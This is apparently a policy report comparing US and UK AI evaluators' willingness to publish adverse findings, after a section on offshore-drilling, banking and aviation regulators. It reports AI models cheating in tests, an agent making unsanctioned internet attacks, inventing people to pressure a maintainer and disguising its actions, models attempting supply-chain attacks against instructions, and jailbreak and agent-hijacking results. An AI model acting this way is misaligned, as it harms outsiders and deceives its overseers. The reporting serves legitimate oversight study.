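The commission thought that many injuries were missing from the figures MMS did receive. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but reported the fewest injuries, and more dangerous rigs should have produced more of both. From 2004 to 2009, American offshore workers died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, as Weaver notes in a law review article on the lessons of the spill. The commission thought differences in regulation were the most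 likely explanation for the gap in death rates.

MMS lacked the data and skills to see where the next serious accident might come from, and it gave way when the industry resisted a rule that the agency thought necessary. Splitting up MMS would not have solved all of this, because a safety agency with no interest in leasing would still have had to get its proposals past the White House budget office.

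### The break-up and the merger

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the reorganisation of MMS on 19 May 2010, while oil was still flowing from the well, and abolished the agency on 18 June, according to the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) eventually took over leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over inspections and enforcement, and a revenue office took over collecting the money.

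The commission welcomed the split but thought it inadequate. ENR reported that the divisions would still answer to the same senior official. The commission wanted a safety agency that stayed in the Interior Department but had its own legal powers. The President would appoint a director with a relevant technical background to a term of five or six years, with the Senate's approval, and the agency's engineers would earn salaries like those at the nuclear regulator. The commission also asked Congress to put the new structure into law so that it would last, as Congress had done when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s.

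It also proposed that oil companies pay for their own regulation through fees, as telecommunications companies do. Inspection fees covered only about 3% of the budget of the agency that replaced MMS. Fees do less to make an overseer dependent if the company has no way to withhold them. A thrift could take its fees from OTS to another regulator by changing its charter, but a company that wants to drill in American federal waters can't choose who inspects it.

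The division between leasing and safety lasted about 15 years. In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would merge BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. On 8 July, senior Democrats asked for an investigation, warning that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the merger order two days later (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

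The department promised to keep all existing safety rules and argued that a single agency would avoid duplication and make better decisions. The offshore industry's trade association complained that splitting administration of the same law between two agencies had caused inconsistencies and delays (Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*). Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, called the merger "yet another handout to the oil industry" (Associated Press's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*, 2026).

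Revenue collection will stay separate, according to Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026), but the new agency will have to both promote drilling and police it. A recent law has increased the pressure to promote drilling by requiring 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades. As recently as 2023, the department reinforced the division between the two regulators by moving responsibility for wind-farm safety from BOEM to BSEE, according to Schuler's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (2026).

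It is too early to know whether the merger will make drilling less safe, but it shows that a reorganisation made by a minister's decision can be easy to reverse. A single order from Burgum undid much of what Salazar's order had begun. The executive also decided to transfer AISI out of DSIT, and a later prime minister could reverse that decision.

### How much of the failure was due to dependence?

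All three overseers knew less than the industries they oversaw, and refusing the industries' help would not have made them better informed. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the 737 MAX crashes.

The oil spill commission wanted the government to make more use of companies' knowledge. It recommended an approach like the "safety case" used in the North Sea, in which a company assesses the dangers of each operation and is responsible for a detailed plan to manage them. It also proposed an industry-run safety institute to audit companies and share lessons from accidents. But an overseer can safely rely on an industry's experts only if it has enough of its own to notice when they get something wrong or leave something out. Graham said that the Interior Department had "lacked the in-house expertise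 to effectively enforce regulation" (KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011)).

Lack of money also explains part of the weak oversight, especially at MMS. Its budget for leasing, environmental and regulatory work stayed flat or fell over two decades, while deepwater oil production boomed. Michael Bromwich, who led the agency that replaced it, told Congress that the number of inspectors was "nowhere near where we need to be", according to the American Geosciences Institute. This shortage would have been a problem even if MMS had never leased any seabed. But a shortage of staff can't excuse OTS in the same way, because its examiners had already found the deficiencies and its managers mainly had to decide to enforce the rules.

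In practice, lack of money and dependence are hard to separate. An agency that can't afford specialists has to trust the company's.

Hindsight can also make the overseers look worse than they were. Mary Kendall, the Interior Department's acting Inspector General, said that the spill had challenged "40 years of generally accepted belief" that existing oversight was good enough. None of the 79 losses of well control that companies reported in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 led to a spill on the scale of Macondo. Soon after the disaster, Resources' *Managing environmental health and safety risks* compared MMS with the FAA and the Environmental Protection Agency to find ways to improve offshore regulation. Few people then expected the next big regulatory scandal to centre on the FAA. This defence is much weaker for OTS, whose examiners had recorded the bank's problems at the time.

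Outright misconduct seems not to have been decisive. In 2008 the Interior Department's Inspector General reported that MMS employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with employees of the companies they regulated. Yet the commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses played any role in the blowout, as the blog Bud's Offshore Energy points out. He had to rely on the companies' cooperation, because the commission had no power to subpoena evidence. If he was right, pressure for revenue and quick permits, together with a lack of skills, was enough to make MMS a weak overseer even without bribery.

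| Overseer | What it depended on | Which step failed | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTS | Fees from the banks it supervised | Acting. Examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, but managers took no public enforcement action until late 2008. | Congress abolished OTS and gave its work to other bank regulators. |
| FAA | Boeing employees who checked designs on its behalf | Mainly finding, because Boeing withheld information. Managers also overruled some of the agency's own specialists. | Congress kept delegation but made the FAA approve the employees and barred their supervisors from interfering. |
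| MMS | Oil companies' data and expertise, in a department that wanted lease revenue | Finding and acting. MMS lacked data on near misses and gave way when the industry opposed new rules. | Salazar divided its work among three bodies. Burgum ordered the merger of two of them in 2026. |

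## Has the American evaluator been able to publish adverse findings?

The American evaluator has published harsh findings about Chinese AI models, but it has released no comparable assessment of an American partner's model since the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only three assessments. It published two more in July, and all five concerned Chinese models.

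A critical public report is probably the strongest pressure that CAISI could put on a developer, since it can't block a release.

### Five public reports

Just Security, which covers national security law and policy, also counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. Comparing them with the 40 evaluations shows only roughly how much the center withheld, because nobody outside it knows which models the total covers or whether it counts several tests of one model separately. Some tests involved unreleased models, and reporting on those could have exposed a company's plans, but that reason for withholding results would no longer apply once the model went on sale.

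The office did report on partners' models under President Biden. NIST's news list includes two tests from 2024 that the office ran with the British institute before the developers released the models. The list also has a later notice about CAISI's collaboration with leading American developers. Such a notice may be suitable for mentioning a flaw that a company has already fixed, but it is poorly suited to reporting a result that the company disputes.

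President Trump's AI Action Plan partly explains the change. It directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI is also supposed to assess what American models can do, but NIST mentions no instruction to publish those results.

CAISI also had little to lose by criticising Chinese developers. It downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, and ran them on its own servers, so it didn't need those companies' cooperation. Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3 for download when CAISI published its report on the model, and the hosting arrangements limited the tests. Still, the Commerce Department had no stake in any of these companies' success. If dependence discourages criticism, we would expect CAISI to publish reports about Chinese companies but not American ones.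 An office that was only following the Action Plan would do the same, so we can't tell from the record which explanation is right. CAISI could also have downloaded OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, without asking. It used gpt-oss as a comparison in its DeepSeek report but didn't publish a separate assessment.

### How critical the reports were

The DeepSeek report of September 2025 was the harshest. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

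Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees the evaluator, used its findings to promote the evaluator's partners. He presented the results as a victory for American companies, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called it dangerous to rely on foreign AI.

CAISI's later reports were more measured. In December, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but behind the leading American ones. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. But CAISI also published a mathematics result in which Kimi scored 93.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8%.

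CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Seven months earlier, it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one. An office interested only in promoting American products would probably have left out the new comparison.

| Chinese model and date of report | Main criticism | Point in the model's favour |
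|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Weak safeguards, and agents that attackers could easily hijack | Downloads had grown rapidly |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Heavy censorship in Chinese | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind American models | Cheaper than a comparable American model on most benchmarks |
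| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Never refused to help build cyberattack tools in one set of tests | Resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with AISI) | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks | More capable than GLM-5.2 on the same tests |

CAISI has also contradicted Chinese developers' claims about their own models. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI said it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it hadn't picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software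 test that isn't public. CAISI can evidently check a developer's advertising and publish the result, but it has not published a similar check of an American partner's claims.

### What the reports revealed about American models

The two July reports do contain potentially alarming results about American models, which CAISI compared with the Chinese ones. One test measured how far a model could get in building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos earned 57.2% of the available points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

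CAISI produced its Kimi K3 report jointly with the British institute, UK AISI. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the American models that were best at hacking averaged 28.5. The testers estimated that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

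These results don't show that a customer could carry out such attacks with the American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers had turned off safeguards that the versions on sale have. Still, CAISI used the figures to show that Kimi K3 was behind, when it could have used them to warn the public about American models.

CAISI may also have underestimated what some models can do. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it turned off the filters around the American models but did not test any versions without trained refusals. The British institute had asked for such versions because a refusal can hide an ability.

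### Changes at the center in 2026

The White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports that some unnamed officials thought so too.

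In May CAISI announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the announcement later disappeared from its website. Unnamed sources told the Journal that White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order on model testing. Transformer also reported the removal and said the Commerce Department gave no explanation.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order, according to the Journal's sources. CAISI continued to test models internally. A White House spokeswoman defended Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was "working closely together".

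CAISI nevertheless published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the Kimi K3 report six days later. The halt may have applied only to some models, or officials may have made an exception for Chinese ones. CAISI then seems to have stopped publishing again. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was no longer publishing its research.

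Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been the center's acting director since then, so the same person is responsible for the evaluator's findings and for its host agency's other work. Also in July, NIST launched a separate platform for grading AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

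By October the administration had renamed the center CAISSI. The three senior officials it planned to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to CNA, an unnamed White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press revealed the informal reporting line to a White House office, citing two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions.

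Officials with different interests agree that the White House was taking more control of the center. One of the October sources worked in the White House and had a reason to defend the change, while the November sources had left government. None of them said whether White House staff had to approve the center's findings or whether anyone had changed a result.

### Decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

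In the summer of 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. The government was therefore willing to harm an American developer's business, but CAISI's findings seem to have played little part in the decision.

The Commerce Department, which hosts CAISI, formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, the real decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president. They included David Sacks, his former AI adviser, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence. Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical abilities, and CAISI seems to have tested it days before Anthropic took it offline.

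Given that timing, a worrying test result could have helped persuade someone. But Politico's list of the officials involved in the White House's first response to Mythos included nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. It was Bessent and Wiles who later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

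CAISI also played only a peripheral part in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer. OpenAI had limited public access to the model after discussions with the administration. The public can't tell whether CAISI thought the model was dangerous, whether it recommended the delay, or whether it later agreed that OpenAI could go ahead.

The companies' safety documents suggest a similarly small role. Transformer noted that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, or the companies may have chosen not to mention them, but its work did not become public through the companies either.

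The administration restricted the models without publishing any finding, which complicates the idea that a government would suppress an adverse finding to protect a developer. Its officials could take public safety seriously and still not want an independent tester, particularly one whose published results might have limited their choices.

### The undisclosed testing framework

The White House kept its voluntary testing framework secret after finishing it in early August. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to AI models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, MeriTalk reported.

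The senators were worried about American companies as well as transparency, arguing that customers might switch to Chinese models if American ones seemed vulnerable to "sudden access disruptions based on a black-box U.S. Government process". On this argument, secrecy can harm the industry it might seem to protect, because buyers can't tell whether the government restricted a model over a test result or for some other reason.

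The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. Despite the agreement, the administration later sent a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director refusing to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

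Cairncross heads that office. He was also one of the officials who reportedly halted CAISI's publications, and Lutnick had invited him to help manage the center. He therefore had influence over the testers, their reports and the public's access to the rules. His office may have good reasons to protect some details, such as how the government tests for hacking ability. Rules about who may publish results, or whether a developer can comment on them first, would help an attacker much less.

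New York responded to weak federal oversight by launching its own testing programme in November. Independent researchers will check companies' work, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. But the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it can't replace federal tests of unreleased models.

### Why does the center publish so little about American models?

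No public account describes an official suppressing or softening a particular finding about an American model. The center published only on Chinese models even before the June halt, so the halt can't fully explain why it published nothing on American ones. At least four motives might have contributed to that gap or to the changes of 2026.

The government has a real reason to be careful about publishing findings on models that can break into computer networks, because attackers could learn from a detailed report which model to use and which safeguards to avoid. Analysts told the Journal that the center would probably share less with the public if security agencies gained more control over testing.

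Yet CAISI published exploit scores for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in July, so officials evidently didn't think all such information was too dangerous to release. Secrecy also doesn't easily explain the deletion in May, since the names of CAISI's new partners were already public. Officials had told CAISI to pause while they implemented the order, but it still wasn't publishing in November, three months after the White House finished the framework.

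The deletion makes more sense as part of a dispute over who should control testing. Some officials complained that the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They also saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain influence. A national security memorandum issued around the same time mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. The plan to move CAISI's leaders to the White House also fits this explanation.

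However, the people describing the rivalry may have been involved in it. An official who had lost influence to Cairncross would have a reason to present a security measure as a power grab.

Hostility to Anthropic is a plausible reason for Burns's removal, which came while the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting in court. Putting a former Anthropic researcher in charge of testing Anthropic's models was also a legitimate concern. But Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, remained the center's head of AI safety, so a past job at a developer was apparently not enough to disqualify someone.

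Hostility to Anthropic doesn't explain much else. The deleted announcement concerned three other companies, and the halt applied to the center's assessments in general. If officials had wanted to use the center against Anthropic, they could have encouraged it to publish a harsh report about Claude. Instead, one of CAISI's last public reports showed that Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of its competitors at building exploits.

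Deference to industry is one possible explanation, and the choice of subjects gives it some support. Lutnick used CAISI's DeepSeek report to promote American AI, and Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process could slow new products. Officials with these priorities would have little interest in publishing a report on GPT-5.5's faults, even if OpenAI never asked them to withhold one.

OpenAI, however, argued for a stronger CAISI. It discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving the center's power, and in June it published a policy blueprint that called for giving the center more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, praised the center's ability to do sophisticated testing. The pressure to stop publishing reportedly came from security officials inside the government, while OpenAI, a company the center tested, supported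 the center. This counts against a simple account in which companies silenced it.

OpenAI's support doesn't prove that it wanted a more outspoken tester, though. It may have preferred a civilian office it had worked with since 2024 to security officials who might delay a release. The blueprint's call for resources and responsibilities, as the Journal described it, also differs from a call for CAISI to publish adverse findings about OpenAI, since a company can want competent testers who report their results in private.

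A shortage of money is a less convincing explanation for the missing reports. The Associated Press's figure of $10 million a year counts only the center's annual allocation. The center is also spreading a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund over two years, and Transformer added half of it to estimate a budget of about $15 million for 2026. Britain's institute has about eight times as much money as the center by the first figure and almost six times as much by the second.

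Either budget is small for the work, and more staff would probably let CAISI test more models in greater depth. But it released its GLM-5.2 report nine days after finishing the assessment, and its Kimi K3 report a week after Moonshot released the model. It had already tested several American models as comparisons for those reports, so publishing short assessments of them would have taken some extra work, but much less than starting from scratch.

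## Has the British evaluator reported adverse findings about its partners?

Britain's AISI has published several findings that American developers probably did not want published. Like CAISI, it can test unreleased models only if the developers agree. In 2026 it nevertheless reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to deceive real people during a test, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations much more often than OpenAI's previous model. But the developers had usually admitted something similar first, and AISI is not known to have publicly advised any of them against a release.

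### Tests of hacking ability

AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, soon after Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

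AISI's own conclusion was more cautious than CEPA's summary of it. AISI said that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. Mythos failed a second exercise modelled on the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed the second exercise in three of ten attempts.

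AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

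On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

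AISI attached a long list of caveats to the result. It had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching for intruders, and a standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to work their way into, although they still had no login details. AISI still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*) because the models had behaved in ways it had not seen before.

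In response to the finding, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to strengthen their defences and said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

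### Tests of how models behave

On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. It had tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and each sometimes took shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Both Anthropic models cheated less often than the three from OpenAI.

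A week later, the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. It had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models through 122 attempts, 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions came from ten of these attempts. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI reported that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it in public.

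AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). It admitted that it had not specifically told the agents to keep away from outsiders, and that in some runs a badly written task had led the agent to believe it had to break the rules to succeed. AISI planned to have METR, a research group that tests AI models, carry out an independent review, and in October it published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

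AISI showed some candour in publishing its own mistake, though it could hardly have kept the incident secret. A maintainer had already caught the malicious code on GitHub, a public website, and AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agent had left behind and alert the users it had contacted.

AISI next built a test of whether other models would do the same. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the target uses. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the network and the people on it, so the tested model could not cause real harm. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times,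 with the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks turned off.

GPT-6 Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour in early testing, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and treated an automated reply as consent in 44%. When the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks in these scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

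The main weakness of the test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave this as its reason for going ahead. It might behave better with real targets. Souly and colleagues conceded that this suspicion might explain part of the increase over older models. But they found that Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and argued that it had disobeyed its instructions either way.

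### Did the findings hurt the developers?

A report that a model is unusually good at hacking can help to sell it, because companies also use such models to find weaknesses in their own networks. The Zero Energy results showed potential customers that GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than its predecessor. They also supported OpenAI's conclusion, published three months earlier in *Path to Astra*, that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. As with the warning about Mythos, publishing the Zero Energy report therefore took little courage, though the report was useful to the organisations that had to defend themselves.

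The findings about behaviour were less flattering to the developers, since few customers want an agent that deceives strangers. But here too, before AISI disclosed its July incident, Anthropic had admitted that Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during its own evaluations, and OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published on 3 September, had also already used results from an early version of the supply-chain test.

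AISI's supply-chain result comes close to publicly contradicting a partner. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had praised Astra for "respecting task boundaries". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also claimed that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But AISI found that Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to commit one serious type of violation.

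Both claims could be true. OpenAI was summarising a range of tests, while AISI had looked for a single kind of misconduct in scenarios designed to provoke it. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's summary would have had a more favourable view of the model. AISI published on 28 September, less than four weeks after the system card, so the finding was still relevant to people deciding whether to use Astra, though it came too late to influence the decision to release the model.

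AISI and its host department have been less pointed about safeguards. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of tests, found that testers could get round every system's safeguards in some way. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* mentioned this in a sentence that also said some companies' models were better protected than others and ended "huge strides are being made". It emphasised that testers now needed several hours, rather than minutes, to find a general way round a model's safety rules. The improvement was real, but a buyer comparing suppliers would have wanted to know which companies had weaker safeguards.

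As of late November, none of the headlines on AISI's blog advised against the release of a model. None named a model from Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI either, although posts that compare several models may cover theirs. The absence of Google is the most surprising. AISI had expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and was testing Gemini 4 Argon by October 2026. CEPA reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, which presumably includes some of Google's. (The author of CEPA's article held a Google policy fellowship.)

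Britain probably has more to lose from a harsh report about Google DeepMind's models than from one about Anthropic's, because DeepMind is based in London. There is also an innocent explanation for AISI's choice of Anthropic and OpenAI as subjects for reports about hacking. Their models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, were the first two to complete AISI's simulated network attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

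### Who decides what AISI publishes?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has explained only part of its procedure. According to its 2024 account of its methods, staff draft a report before testing that covers the methods, the scoring and the kind of headline claims they expect to make. AISI's research directors and outside advisers comment on the plans, and the draft needs approval before testing starts. This should make it harder to change a test or play down its results after an awkward finding, but outsiders could confirm that only by comparing the draft with the final version.

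AISI tries to give a developer its results before release, but the same account doesn't say whether the developer also sees a draft of what AISI will tell the public, whether it can ask for cuts, or whether AISI needs its consent to publish. It also doesn't say who in the host department, if anyone, must approve a report. AISI's public summary of the July incident and the paper on GPT-6 Astra don't answer these questions either. This is a serious gap, because the published reports wouldn't show whether a developer or minister had blocked others.

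AISI and the developers show signs of coordinating. Axios reported that on the day AISI disclosed the July incident, OpenAI published a blog post about a case that another outside tester had found. OpenAI also gave its own account of AISI's test, including AISI's admission that it had not told the agents how they could use the internet. The paper on Astra quotes the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it acts, which AISI could read in full, so OpenAI probably knew the paper was coming. Advance notice lets a developer correct errors and protect trade secrets, which is reasonable as long as the developer can't also block the findings.

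Some of AISI's findings reach the public through developers' own system cards, where the developer chooses the wording and can revise it later. Six days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI made the section on alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends) more cautious, with a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable.

An American finding has become public in the same way. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and about half the time they could take control of the systems it was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

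CAISI has therefore found more problems with American models than appear in its own reports. OpenAI presented the episode as successful cooperation, and it may well have been. But a company has less reason to volunteer a finding that it disputes or hasn't fixed.

### Why does the British record differ from the American one?

Money partly explains the difference between AISI and CAISI. AISI has a much larger budget and, according to Transformer, more than three times the staff. CAISI would have had trouble sparing people for five months to build something like Zero Energy.

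But the American office was also small in 2024, when it published more about its partners. Its two joint reports with AISI that year covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and it already depended on the Commerce Department and on voluntary agreements. The administration and its instructions then changed, so political direction probably explains more of the later silence than money does. The 2024 reports were less critical than AISI's 2026 reports, though, which weakens the comparison.

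Ministers have consistently supported AISI. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set it up, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. A former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. AISI continued to publish after it moved to the Cabinet Office, whereas CAISI stopped as the White House took more control of it. An evaluator close to the centre of government can evidently keep publishing if the people there want its findings published.

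In 2026 ministers had reason to welcome AISI's warnings. Andy Burnham said on 30 November that AI had reached a "tipping point" and called for a global agreement, and AISI announced the Zero Energy result the next day, which supported his argument. The warnings may also have helped AISI, which has no legal powers and needs to show ministers that its work matters. That need gives an evaluator an incentive to publish alarming results about what models can do, which is a different bias from protecting developers. Ministers' support would face a harder test if AISI found a serious fault in a model the government itself was using, such as the one behind the GOV.UK assistant.

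AISI published the Mythos evaluation and the results on cheating while it was still part of DSIT, so its later move out of the department doesn't explain its openness. Its most damaging report about Anthropic did appear two weeks after the move, which separated AISI from the GOV.UK project.

National interest is a more plausible explanation. If Anthropic or OpenAI loses sales, most of the harm falls on the American economy. In 2026 CAISI's critical reports were about Chinese companies, while AISI's were about American and Chinese ones. We would expect this pattern if officials in both countries avoided embarrassing their own industries. The lack of a prominent report on Google DeepMind would also fit. But Britain also wants investment and products from American companies, and AISI has still criticised their models.

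Comparing only two countries can't show which of these explanations is right. Britain and the United States differ in their evaluators' budgets, staff and political support and in how many developers they host, and any of these differences might explain what the evaluators publish. A critical AISI report on a Gemini model would be more informative than another one on Claude or GPT, because it would involve the same evaluator and budget but a developer that Britain has more reason to protect.

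## What does a legal mandate change?

A legal mandate sets out an evaluator's duties and powers in statute, so a minister or president can't take them away with an instruction. No statute protected AISI's or CAISI's right to publish. AISI published awkward findings about American developers because ministers let it. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments on the instructions of White House officials.

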